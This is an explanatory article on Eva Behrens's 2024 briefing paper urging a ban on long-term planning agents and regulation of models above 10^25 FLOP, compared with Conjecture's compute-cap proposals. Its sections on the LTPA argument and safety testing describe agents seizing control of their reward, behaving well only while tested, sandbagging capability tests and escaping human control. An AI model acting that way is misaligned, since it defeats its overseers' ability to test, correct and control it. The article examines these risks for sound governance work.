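# Eva Behrens and the argument for pausing frontier AI development

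## Who is Eva Behrens, and what has she published on limiting AI?

Eva Behrens is a policy researcher who has specialised in the international governance of advanced artificial intelligence. Her documented case for holding back some AI development is one short briefing paper, *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* (Behrens, Janků and colleagues, 2024). Her employer, a think tank then called the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG) and now the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), published it in May 2024, just before the summit. The paper urged the participating governments to prohibit one class of AI system until developers can show that it is safe, and to regulate all models above a certain size.

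The dispute over pausing concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and those about to exceed them. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, and developers build a range of other systems on top of it, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. Most AI in daily use falls outside the dispute. The current web version of CFG's briefing paper, *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, gives software that picks a route to work or recognises a face to unlock a phone as examples of AI that worries nobody at this level.

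### Career

According to CFG's staff profile *Eva Behrens* (as of January 2025), Behrens holds degrees in mechanical engineering and China studies and a Master of Public Administration from University College London, where she also researched national innovation systems. She worked on strategic foresight (planning for several possible futures) with the OECD, the intergovernmental body for economic policy, and on technology and trade at the Federation of German Industries. Her OECD work dealt with fiscal policy, and in Germany she covered industrial policy and economic relations between China and Europe, according to her Center for Data Innovation author page, *Eva Behrens*.

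She then became a policy fellow at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that listed her focus as AI policy in Europe. She moved to CFG in June 2023, according to *Eva Behrens*, an entry in The Org, a third-party directory of company staff. The same entry lists her as a fellow at Entrepreneur First from January 2023 onwards, which would overlap with both think-tank posts, so its dates may be unreliable.

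At CFG, Behrens was an Advanced AI Researcher working on policy. She listed her interests as the international governance of advanced AI, hardware, and rules for managing AI risk. Her profile emphasizes coordination between countries on the most powerful systems, which suits her background in trade, industry and foresight. The briefing paper likewise calls on states to agree on common rules, and it cites other people's research for much of the technical case.

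### Her writing before 2024

The Center for Data Innovation is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. According to ITIF's *Center for Data Innovation*, it aims to promote policies that maximise the benefits of data-driven innovation. Behrens went from there to calling for a prohibition on a class of AI systems, but her articles don't show that she changed sides, mainly because they are about other subjects.

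Her first known commentary there, *Social Media Should Not Be Blamed for Lower Trust in Public Institutions* (11 October 2022), responded to a survey by Eurofound, an EU agency that studies living and working conditions. The survey found that people who prefer social media for news trust institutions less, and Eurofound's director took this as proof that social media lowers trust. Behrens objected that the survey had found only a correlation. She cited Reuters Institute data, covering 46 markets, that showed trust falling around political upheavals such as Brexit. In the same data, younger people both used social media more and trusted institutions less, so age alone might account for part of the pattern. She also thought the director's reasoning would ultimately lead to censorship.

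A week later she wrote about a technical dispute in the EU Council. The Czech presidency had proposed allowing Europe's new electronic identity scheme to identify people by record matching, which compares names, birth dates and addresses across databases, instead of by a unique number for each citizen. Behrens argued in *Record Matching Will Make European Electronic IDs Error-Prone and Inconvenient* (2022) that the method confuses people who share a name and a birthday, loses track of women who change their names when they marry, and attracts hackers because it relies on sensitive data. She cited Estonia, which has had electronic IDs with unique numbers since 2002, as a counterexample. She saw the Czech plan as a political compromise that put attitudes to privacy ahead of a workable design.

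The third commentary, *The European Commission's Anti-SLAPP Directive is a Step in the Right Direction*, published on 24 February 2023, is about SLAPPs, lawsuits that powerful people or organisations bring to frighten journalists and activists into silence. Behrens (2023) welcomed an EU proposal that would let courts dismiss such cases and make the claimant pay. The proposal covered only cross-border cases, and most SLAPPs are domestic, so she wanted every member state to pass its own law as well.

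In two of the three articles, Behrens asked for more law, or a more uniform European scheme, than politicians had proposed, so she was not opposed to regulation in those years. The article on social media contains the only passage a critic could use against her later work. In it she told policymakers to avoid quick conclusions when the implications are drastic and the evidence is inconsistent, yet the 2024 paper asks for a drastic measure against a danger that is still largely a forecast. The comparison is only partly fair, because in 2022 she was objecting to a causal claim that the data did not support. She and her co-authors argued openly from precaution in 2024, saying that safety measures should come before a high-risk technology. That argument does not depend on the harm having already occurred.

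AI comes up in her interviews for the Center, though the opinions are her interviewees'. The most relevant is *5 Q’s for Emre Kazim, COO and Co-Founder of Holistic AI*, in which Behrens asked Kazim, whose company is a London auditing firm, how to audit an algorithm and what private auditors would do once governments began to regulate. Kazim said an auditor first looks at how a system is used and who is responsible for it, then identifies the risks that matter in that setting, tests for them and proposes remedies. For example, he said a hiring tool needs a test for bias, while a trading algorithm needs one for robustness and performance. He expected the EU's AI Act to become the de facto global standard.

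Kazim's method suits a product with a known purpose but is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can list in advance. He also did not discuss the risk that most concerned Behrens and her co-authors in 2024, a system forming goals its makers cannot see. Behrens's other interviews were with founders and managers of technology companies. The latest known one, with Omar Tabba of BrainBox AI, is dated 14 June 2023 in the Center for Data Innovation's listings.

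It is unclear whether Behrens's view of AI regulation changed, because no article from before 2024 has been found in which she takes a position on it. The Center for Data Innovation published a good deal on the subject in early 2023, including an argument that the AI Act should be technology-neutral and another that the EU was "regulating by outrage", but her colleague Patrick Grady signed both.

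### The open letter of March 2023

While Behrens was contributing to the Center, the idea of a pause reached a wide public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, issued an open letter to AI laboratories. A few days later Michael Richards (2023), who worked on technology policy at the US Chamber of Commerce, reported that the letter asked all laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The signatories held that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. They also wanted developers to work with policymakers to build governance systems faster. Just over 31,000 people signed the letter, according to an opinion piece on ArcaMax.

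The letter set its limit at systems "more powerful than GPT-4". This was easy to understand but hard to enforce, because a model's power has no unit of measurement and a laboratory may not know how capable a model will be until it has trained it. The 2024 briefing paper avoids this problem by basing its limit on the amount of computation, which a developer can estimate before training begins.

Daniel Castro, the Center's director, answered the letter on 29 March 2023 in ITIF's *The Sky Is Not Falling* (2023). He said the letter's supporters had no evidence that models like GPT-4 posed an unprecedented existential risk, and he called their comparison of such models with human cloning and eugenics outrageous. He argued that a pause would give China an advantage and that the greater danger for most people was that AI would arrive too slowly, harming healthcare, climate policy and safety at work.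 ITIF describes itself in its notice of the statement as independent and nonpartisan, and a press account it reproduces, *AI’s Great “Pause” Debate* (2023), calls it "industry-funded".

Castro, the Center's director, issued the statement in his own name. Behrens, a fellow there, had published at the Center the month before and did so again in June, but she may not have shared his view, and there is no record of what she thought of the letter. The Center had publicly rejected a pause before she left for CFG. A year after that rejection, she put her name to a paper asking for a narrower kind of halt.

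### The Bletchley summit

Between the letter and the briefing paper, the United Kingdom hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. By CFG's count, representatives of 28 countries attended, along with industry leaders and AI experts. In the resulting Bletchley Declaration, the governments stated that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, and named biotechnology and cybersecurity as areas of concern.

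Behrens and colleagues based their appeal on this document. They quoted the signatories' acknowledgement that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and their view that many of the risks are inherently international and call for cooperation. They also reminded the signatories of their promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the threats.

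The declaration supports their diagnosis better than their remedy. The words "as appropriate" let each government decide what action a threat requires, if any, and nothing in the passages they quote commits anyone to a prohibition. In the briefing paper, they acknowledged part of this gap, writing that the signatories had not yet agreed on criteria for distinguishing AI systems that pose catastrophic risks from the rest. Much of the paper is an attempt to supply such criteria in time for the next summit, in Seoul.

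### Who wrote the briefing paper

The May 2024 PDF lists Eva Behrens, David Janků, Bengüsu Özcan and Max Reddel as authors. It also lists Behrens as the contact for more information, with her title and email address. CFG's current web version lists only Janků, Özcan and Reddel as authors.

Behrens is listed first in the PDF, but the four surnames are in alphabetical order, so her position is weak evidence that she led the work. Her role as contact is somewhat better evidence. The recommendations are a joint product, written throughout as "we", and it would be wrong to credit her alone with any of them.

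The two versions make the same recommendations, but the web page also opens with a note on how to read the paper's computing threshold and a short explanation of frontier AI, neither of which is in the PDF. Behrens's name is missing from the web page, so the PDF is the safer guide to what she endorsed.

It is also the only text on restricting AI development that can be firmly connected with her. There is no known text on a moratorium that she wrote for Conjecture, an AI company that urged a stronger halt in 2023, or for an online forum.

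### Thresholds, caps and moratoriums

Proposals to limit frontier AI often use training compute as their measure. Developers train a model by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, in response to data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The figure in the briefing paper is 10^25 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to complete that many. Ten thousand such chips working in parallel would need a little under twelve days, if none of them ever stood idle. Regulators find compute attractive partly because few organisations can afford the hardware needed to train on this scale.

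A number like this can be used as a compute threshold or a compute cap. Suppose a company plans to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the law sets a threshold at 10^25, the company may train the model once it complies with special rules, which might require testing or reporting. If the law sets a cap at 10^25, no one may train a model that large, whatever precautions they take.

A moratorium, or pause, is a halt to development beyond some limit, and it differs from other restrictions in how it ends. It can run for a fixed time, such as the minimum of six months in the open letter, or until someone meets a condition. The length of a conditional pause depends largely on how hard the condition is and who decides that a developer has met it. A halt "until proven safe" could be short if researchers find a convincing method of proof, and could last indefinitely if they do not. A cap can supply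 the limit for a moratorium, for instance if governments forbid all training above 10^25 FLOP for two years.

The briefing paper uses 10^25 FLOP as a threshold for regulation. Above that threshold, developers would also be barred from publishing a model's trained parameters for anyone to run or alter. The paper's proposed halt on development is conditional and applies to one class of system, defined by its capabilities rather than its training compute.

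## What does her 2024 paper want stopped, and why?

The briefing paper contains five recommendations. Behrens and colleagues urged the governments meeting in Seoul to:

1. prohibit the development of "long-term planning agents" (LTPAs) until proven safe;
2. treat AI models trained on 10^25 FLOP or more as high-risk, and regulate them accordingly;
3. prohibit the open-sourcing of those models, meaning the publication of their code and trained parameters;
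4. hold AI safety summits biannually, and pick a host country to follow France;
5. keep catastrophic risk as the central focus of those summits.

Only the ban on LTPAs would halt any development, and it would apply regardless of a model's size. The 10^25 FLOP figure is a threshold above which models would face rules, unlike the cap on compute that Conjecture urged in 2023. Behrens and her co-authors did not say what those rules should contain.

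They opposed open-sourcing advanced models because, although training one takes a great deal of money and expertise, other people can put it to harmful use fairly cheaply once its parameters are public. The uses they feared were persuasion, bioweapons and cyberattacks. They also asked future summits to work out a security protocol for open releases, which suggests that they did not see a flat ban as permanent.

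The two requests about summits are procedural. "Biannual" presumably means twice a year, since Seoul came six months after Bletchley. Frequent meetings would help governments follow the technology, and a narrow agenda would let each country govern the rest of its AI sector as it liked.

### The argument against long-term planning agents

Behrens and colleagues define an LTPA as a system that can devise and carry out complex, multi-step strategies. It acts partly on rewards that people assign and partly on internal goals that it generates itself and its makers cannot see. The rewards are part of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program scores what the system does and adjusts the system to score higher.

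In three short paragraphs, the paper argues that an LTPA may diverge from its makers' intentions and develop harmful goals of its own. Current tests cannot clearly document or predict such goals, so a developer could build a dangerous agent without knowing it. The paper also argues that safety measures for a high-risk technology should come before its development. It concludes that governments should prohibit LTPAs "until and if" developers know how to build ones that are "understandable, transparent, fully controllable".

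The definition of an LTPA includes hidden goals, so a fully transparent LTPA is a contradiction in terms. A regulator applying the definition literally would also have to show that a system has hidden goals before the ban applied to it, and the argument for the ban is that tests cannot show this. The ban could work only if the law presumed that capable planners have hidden goals and left it to developers to prove otherwise.

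### Where the idea came from

The briefing paper takes the term and the ban from an article in *Science* that it links to. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published on 5 April 2024, about six weeks before the summit, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) called on governments to ban developers from building sufficiently capable LTPAs and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. The lead author, Michael Cohen, was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. His co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists to warn of extinction risk from AI.

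Their argument concerns agents trained to maximise reward. Suppose a company trains an agent to run a warehouse and gives it a high score whenever orders leave on time. The agent can earn that score by sending out orders, but if it is capable enough, it can also take control of the computer that records the score. People who might switch that computer off would then threaten its reward. Cohen and colleagues write that an advanced system that maximises reward has a strong incentive "to take humans out of the loop, if it has the opportunity".

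Cohen gave the assumptions behind this in a September 2024 interview with Jakub Kraus, host of the *Center for AI Policy Podcast*. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, and it must act rationally when uncertain, gathering information whenever the benefit outweighs what it gives up. It must not rule out in advance that tampering with its own feedback would bring high reward. It must be able to experiment with that feedback without giving up much, and a successful takeover must be possible. He argued that an agent that met all these conditions would probably escape human control, and that human extinction would be a likely side effect.

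The assumption about tampering is the easiest to doubt. Most people would not plug themselves into a machine that supplied pleasant experiences for ever, and Cohen admitted to Kraus that nobody understands the brain well enough to say why. He thought reinforcement learners would differ, because their algorithm is designed to make them choose whatever maximises reward, and an agent that considers different possible sources of reward will do better at that. This is a good argument about an ideal reward-maximiser, but it's less clear how well it describes the systems that companies train, and Cohen said it does not predict which kinds of agent people will build. He called the chatbots of 2024 technically reinforcement learners, though weak ones whose ability came mostly from imitating human text. He would have exempted pure imitators of human behaviour from the ban.

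Behrens and her co-authors borrowed Cohen's argument but changed the source of the danger. Cohen's definition, as Kraus read it out, covers an algorithm designed to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Such an agent is dangerous because it pursues its goal too well, even if the goal is visible. In the briefing paper, the danger comes from goals that nobody can see. If Cohen is right, an agent with fully transparent goals could still be dangerous, so "fully controllable" is the most important of the briefing paper's three conditions for lifting the ban.

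Cohen and colleagues would ban only LTPAs above some level of capability, whereas the briefing paper's recommendation has no such limit. Its introduction mentions "highly capable" systems, so its authors may have thought the limit too obvious to repeat, but a legislator would have to add it.

### Which systems would the ban cover?

Neither text specifies how many steps or how much time makes planning "long-term". Behrens and colleagues listed Devin, an autonomous software engineer, among the recent advances that made action urgent, but did not say whether it was an LTPA.

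The question has become more pressing since then. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites evaluations in which Anthropic's Claude matched or beat good human programmers on tasks that took a few hours, while people still did better on longer ones. Agents have improved a lot since those tests. Developers also rely more on reinforcement learning than they did in 2024, which brings their products closer to the kind of system Cohen described. A coding agent that works alone for hours clearly carries out multi-step strategies. The briefing paper's definition also requires a system to have goals of its own, which is much harder to establish.

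Other researchers have looked for something easier to measure. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) proposed limiting how much of a "property X" each system may have, where X is a cluster of traits such as planning, strategic awareness and agent-like behaviour. The limit would be a matter of degree, but someone would still have to find a way to measure X.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes limiting the number of actions an AI agent may take autonomously in sequence. If experience has shown that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow 100, and then gradually raise the limit. Sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions would be banned until the evidence extended that far. This rule is easier to enforce than one about hidden goals, because inspectors can count actions. Its weakness is that it extrapolates from past behaviour.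 Osogami also warns that an agent might act harmlessly until a predetermined date, and such an agent would pass at every length tested before then.

### What would prove an agent safe?

Cohen described to Kraus a dilemma in testing whether an agent would seize control. If the testers give the agent a real opportunity, it may succeed. If they give it a fake one, the test works only while the agent is fooled, and an agent that recognises the test has every reason to behave well until its release. Cohen expected that researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that such tests work on the best agents of the day, and that none of those papers would apply to the first agent able to recognise the test.

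This is a stronger claim than the briefing paper's, which is that only *current* methods fall short. It is also awkward for developers, because no behavioural test result would count in an agent's favour. Cohen answered that proof has to come from theory. He believed that some LTPAs could be entirely benign and that governments should relax the rules once science could identify them. He had also designed an agent that works in a sealed room and pursues only rewards it receives before the door opens. It would have no incentive to influence the outside world, but he conceded that it would be inconvenient for many commercial uses.

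The tools available to a developer who wanted a licence today are much more modest. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use, including reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The technology behind fifteen of them is already in commercial production. But they are ready only where the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium capability, and none of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state. Ansari was mostly rating defences against people who misuse or conceal a model. Proving that an agent has no wish to escape would be harder still, and the briefing paper does not specify the standard of proof or the body that would apply it.

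So the ban would probably last a long time, and the case for precaution has to be strong enough to justify that. Behrens and colleagues said their measure would not undermine the potential future benefits of LTPAs. That is true only if someone eventually produces the proof, and even then everyone goes without the benefits until that happens.

According to *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), the international scientific report on AI safety found that scams and privacy violations are already doing harm, but that the evidence for loss of control is partial, though possibly increasing, and experts' predictions therefore differ widely. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues against setting too high a standard of evidence for regulation, because doing so can make it harder to gather the information that good governance needs. That argument strongly supports reporting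 duties, but it is weaker support for a prohibition, which would also stop developers from building the agents that researchers most need to study.

### Which models exceed 10^25 FLOP?

The threshold is far more precise than the definition of an LTPA. For most language models, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen while the model makes its prediction, and roughly four happen while the training program works out how to correct it.

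| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compared with 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | about 3 × 10^23 FLOP | about one thirtieth |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15 trillion | about 4 × 10^25 FLOP | nearly four times |

Osogami uses the same rule for Llama. Meta published that model's parameters in July 2024, two months after the briefing paper came out. If governments had adopted the recommendations at Seoul, Meta could still have trained the model and sold access to it, under whatever rules applied, but it could not have released the parameters.

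The example counts against one of the paper's reassurances. Behrens and colleagues wrote that the ban on open-sourcing would spare most research, because the open models researchers use are typically too small to qualify, and that their threshold would cover only a "small number" of high-risk models. Kumar and Manning (2025) report in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. They warned that the median is probably too low, since their data leave out models that never became notable.

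Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that a company that rents out chips could check a developer's compute figure without seeing the model. Nobody is yet required to make this check, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing rules rely on the figures developers report, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

### Should the threshold fall or rise?

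Behrens and colleagues wrote that governments must periodically lower the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. They are right about algorithms, because if better methods let developers reach the same capability with a quarter of the compute, a threshold meant to catch that capability should fall from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Faster or cheaper chips, by contrast, do not change what a model trained with 10^25 operations can do, as Heim and Koessler point out. They only let more organisations afford that much training, which brings more companies under the rules and adds to regulators' work. If anything, that is a reason to raise the threshold.

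According to the undated note on the current web version of Behrens and colleagues' paper, the threshold should rise once models at or above 10^25 FLOP are "considered to be safe". The note describes that level as the "unknown frontier", beyond which nobody knows how capable or safe a model will be. The text below the note still includes the downward adjustment. Behrens is not among the authors listed on that version, so the change of emphasis may not be hers.

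A threshold meant to track a fixed level of danger falls as algorithms improve, while one meant to track the limit of what people understand rises as they learn more. Regulators can make both adjustments at once if they think in terms of capability. For example, if testing has satisfied them about every model as capable as those that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024, and algorithms have since become four times as efficient, the new threshold would be 10^26 divided by four, or 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is higher than the original threshold, but by much less than if regulators followed the note alone.

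The calculation needs a measure of "effective compute", which adjusts raw operations for the quality of the algorithms. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using this measure for now, because researchers have not agreed on how to calculate it and a developer can't know the figure before training. A cruder option is to tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year up to 2028. That number is stable and manageable, but the rule would release a model from regulation just because someone else built a bigger one.

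### Does training compute still measure risk?

The case for compute rested on the fact that, for years, language models trained with more of it made better predictions and could do more. Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (early 2025) that this pattern might be ending. Leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest runs of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. They were getting better results from models that reason at length before they answer. That reasoning happens at inference, while the model is in use, so measures of training compute don't include it.

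By September 2026, Ansari considered it false that training compute determines capability at the frontier. A task that requires a model trained on 10^26 FLOP when the model must answer in one pass may require only 10^24 FLOP when the model can make many attempts or reason for longer. That is a hundredth of the training compute and well below the threshold.

Reinforcement learning is the easier part of the objection to answer, because it is still training and regulators can count its compute. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a family of language models, follows the EU's guidelines on measuring compute. Its totals include the reinforcement-learning stages and the compute from 32 extra chips that ran throughout each stage just to score the model's answers. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count pretraining alone, partly because later training usually added only about 1%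 to the total. That reason weakens as companies use more compute for reinforcement learning. The briefing paper does not say which stages count.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the logarithms of training and inference compute, each with its own weight, so that a model could make up for less of one with more of the other. But inference compute is harder to total, because a developer knows the training total once training ends, whereas inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Osogami adds that it is unclear what counts as a single run when agents store results and reuse them later, or when many copies work on the same problem.

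The best reply accepts most of this criticism but gives the threshold a smaller role. Heim and Koessler treat training compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. It suits that role better than any other measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, it is cheap to calculate, and cutting it generally makes the model weaker. Capability tests are more informative, but they can be run only once the model exists, and a company or even the model itself may deliberately lower the results. They also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. For that reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) keeps compute as the main trigger and proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the limit. Ansari agrees that thresholds remain useful for screening, as long as other controls apply once a model is in use.

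That reply is enough to defend the second recommendation, which only classifies models, but not the ban on open-sourcing, where compute alone determines what a developer may do. Heim and Koessler generally oppose this use of compute, though they would accept precautionary measures that regulators can lift once a model proves harmless. Behrens and her co-authors did not provide a way to exempt individual models on those grounds.

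The ban on LTPAs does not mention compute, but the objection could still apply to its enforcement. When Kraus asked how a law could draw the line, Cohen suggested listing the dangerous capabilities and estimating the resources needed to produce them, with training compute as one rough guide. He said an agent would be safe below 10 to the "20 something" FLOP, or maybe 10 to the "30 something". An agent that did most of its planning at inference might stay under either figure.

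## How does her position compare with Conjecture's call for a moratorium?

Conjecture is a London company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour launched in April 2022. It works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the outcomes people want. In 2023 it called for a much broader halt than the briefing paper's ban on LTPAs, and one of its staff drafted a treaty to cap training compute worldwide.

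### Why Conjecture wanted to stop

Conjecture sets out its case in *An introduction to Alignment* (2023), which argues that most safety techniques for current AI systems will stop working as the systems grow more powerful. It also says that researchers cannot assume a convenient limit on what a future system will be able to do, and cannot learn by trial and error because the first serious failure of a very powerful system could be catastrophic. It adds that an AI system reacts to the people studying it, a problem similar to the one Cohen described, in which an agent recognises that it is being tested.

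Conjecture added that capabilities were advancing far faster than safety research. It concluded that the best approach was "first to buy time", while working on the smaller problem of keeping AI below superintelligence. It said that building ever larger models in the hope of reaching superintelligence was "reckless, and needs to stop".

The claim about safety techniques is a forecast, and it supports a halt only if nobody can tell in advance which model will be too powerful for them. Otherwise developers could continue until they were close to building that model. Conjecture also had a commercial interest in a moratorium. It was developing an alternative called Cognitive Emulation, meant to produce systems with predictable limits by imitating human-like reasoning. A 2023 paper with a Conjecture co-author conceded that such systems could not compete with conventional models given more compute,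 and a ban on scaling would have removed those competitors.

### What its staff believed

Maris Sala polled Conjecture's employees in April 2023, and Conjecture (2023) published the results on 22 May. Twenty-three people replied. Sala asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 70% and the mean 59%. For a second question, which also included deliberate misuse, the median was 80% and the mean 71%. Each question received 22 answers, none below 10%.

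Eighteen people also estimated when developers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The most common answers were 2030 and 2035. The question's wording came from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the public forecast was 2031. Sala thought that forecast had probably influenced the respondents.

The survey is decent evidence that Conjecture's staff believed what the company was telling governments, but poor evidence about the risk itself, because people who expect AI to end in disaster are more likely to join a company founded to prevent one. The questions also set no time limit, and Sala could only guess that respondents had this century in mind. Everyone at Conjecture who answered put the risk at 10% or more. For comparison, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial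 Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

### One laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) proposed a single international institution with a monopoly on advanced AI. Andrea Miotti was the only one of the three at Conjecture, though the company listed the paper among its publications.

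Countries that joined MAGIC would forbid everyone else from doing training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs. The authors thought this would need no new domestic monitoring because those companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. Later, members would keep a register of advanced chips. They would also restrict exports of chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

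MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move to stronger models; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Members would share the benefits, starting with narrow scientific tools.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that concentrating safety research in one place could slow it down, so they suggested a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a less secure alternative. They also acknowledged that if a method for getting more out of small models leaked, it would make the largest models more dangerous. They did not discuss whether governments would ever agree to the plan, and they said little about how members would decide that a stronger model was safe to build, although a monopoly makes that decision far more important.

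### The compute cap

The draft treaty was meant to turn the moratorium into law. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, divided AI systems into tiers:

- Up to 10^21 FLOP, the treaty would impose no special rules.
- Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they were following safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits.
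- Above 10^24 FLOP, states would prohibit development, deployment, transfer, possession and use, for civilian and military purposes alike.

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 300 times the lower threshold and about a third of the cap. Llama 3.1 405B used about 40 times the cap. Because the treaty forbids possession and use as well as training, companies would have to withdraw any model above the cap that they had already released, if the treaty were read literally.

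A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence however little compute they need. This covers the possibility that someone finds a much more efficient way to build them. But it requires regulators to judge what counts as human-level, and a compute limit is appealing in large part because it avoids such judgements.

States would report where they kept large concentrations of advanced chips, report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, and rehearse stopping a training run. The treaty leaves independent inspections and an international enforcement agency to later negotiations, which it commits states to conduct in good faith, so each state would mostly be policing itself when the treaty came into force.

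### Gating critical experiments

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) recommended MAGIC, the cap and a third measure, "gating critical experiments", for the Bletchley summit. By then Miotti was also working at ControlAI, a campaign group, as was Akash Wasil. Under the third measure, a company would have to convince regulators that the risk of extinction was acceptably low before training a model in the middle tier.

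They suggested that a company might, for example, have to show that it understands how the model reaches its conclusions, that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that breaking the model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. They acknowledged that experts do not yet know how to show "affirmative safety". If regulators applied the standard strictly, it would therefore work as a ban at first, and it could stop companies from training even models smaller than GPT-3.

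Miotti and Wasil preferred gating to responsible scaling policies, under which a company tests its own models for dangerous abilities and promises to add safeguards if it finds them. They objected that these policies treat a model as safe until testers show otherwise, and that a company may abandon its voluntary policy if it thinks a competitor is behaving recklessly. Governments could resolve the second objection by making the policies law, but the first would remain because no set of tests can cover every danger.

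Under their timetable, one major country would adopt a cap, a second summit would consider the treaty six months after Bletchley, and most major AI powers would sign within a year. The second summit met on schedule, in Seoul, but no such treaty followed.

### Should people who want a halt say so?

In the autumn of 2023, Leahy and Alfour accused many of their allies of dishonesty. The two had met people who privately wanted all progress towards AGI to stop but thought this infeasible. In public, these people supported milder measures and kept quiet about their real view for fear of seeming extreme. Leahy and Alfour called this lying because it predictably leads others to believe something false.

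They also thought staying silent was bad strategy. People had often told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with a halt, and each person who stayed silent made that claim more credible. They argued that the position would no longer look extreme if prominent researchers and funders all said openly that progress should stop.

One commenter replied that someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided they do not deny preferring $20. Another, who worked in animal advocacy, doubted that other social movements would have achieved anything without compromise. A third asked whether most people at the organisations concerned actually wanted a halt, and worried that others would mistake sincere disagreement for dishonesty.

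The wage example answers the charge of lying but not the complaint about strategy. If everyone campaigns for $15, a legislator may never learn that many campaigners would prefer $20. Campaigners can address both concerns by stating both positions, and ControlAI has since done roughly that. According to its profile *Andrea Miotti*, the group, which Miotti now runs, calls for a prohibition on superintelligent AI. Its British campaign asks the government for an easier step, formally recognising superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 UK lawmakers had backed this by July 2026.

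There is no evidence that Behrens privately wanted a wider halt than she asked for, so Leahy and Alfour's accusation does not fairly apply to her.

### How the briefing paper differs

| | Behrens and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|
| What states would ban | LTPAs of any size; open-weight release of models at or above 10^25 FLOP | All models above 10^24 FLOP; human-level AI and superintelligence of any size |
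| Where lesser rules begin | 10^25 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP |
| Who would enforce the ban | Not specified | Each state, and later an international agency |
| What would end it | Developers know how to build transparent, fully controllable LTPAs | The agency has compelling evidence that it can build such systems safely |

Miotti's cap is a tenth of the briefing paper's threshold. The treaty would ban models above the cap, while the briefing paper would only regulate models above its threshold. A chatbot trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be illegal under the treaty but would not count as high-risk under the briefing paper.

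The briefing paper can be stricter than the treaty on agents, so it is not simply a milder version of Conjecture's proposal. An LTPA trained with less than 10^21 FLOP would be illegal under the briefing paper but would fall below the treaty's compute tiers. The treaty's other clause might still cover it, depending on a judgement about how capable or dangerous it was. This difference matters more if Osogami is right that the capabilities of such agents come primarily from computation during use.

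Both proposals would keep their bans until someone showed that the technology was safe. Miotti's agency would work out how to build it safely, while the briefing paper doesn't assign that work to anyone. The drawback is that the same agency would judge the evidence, and after spending years building the systems it would have reasons to find them safe.

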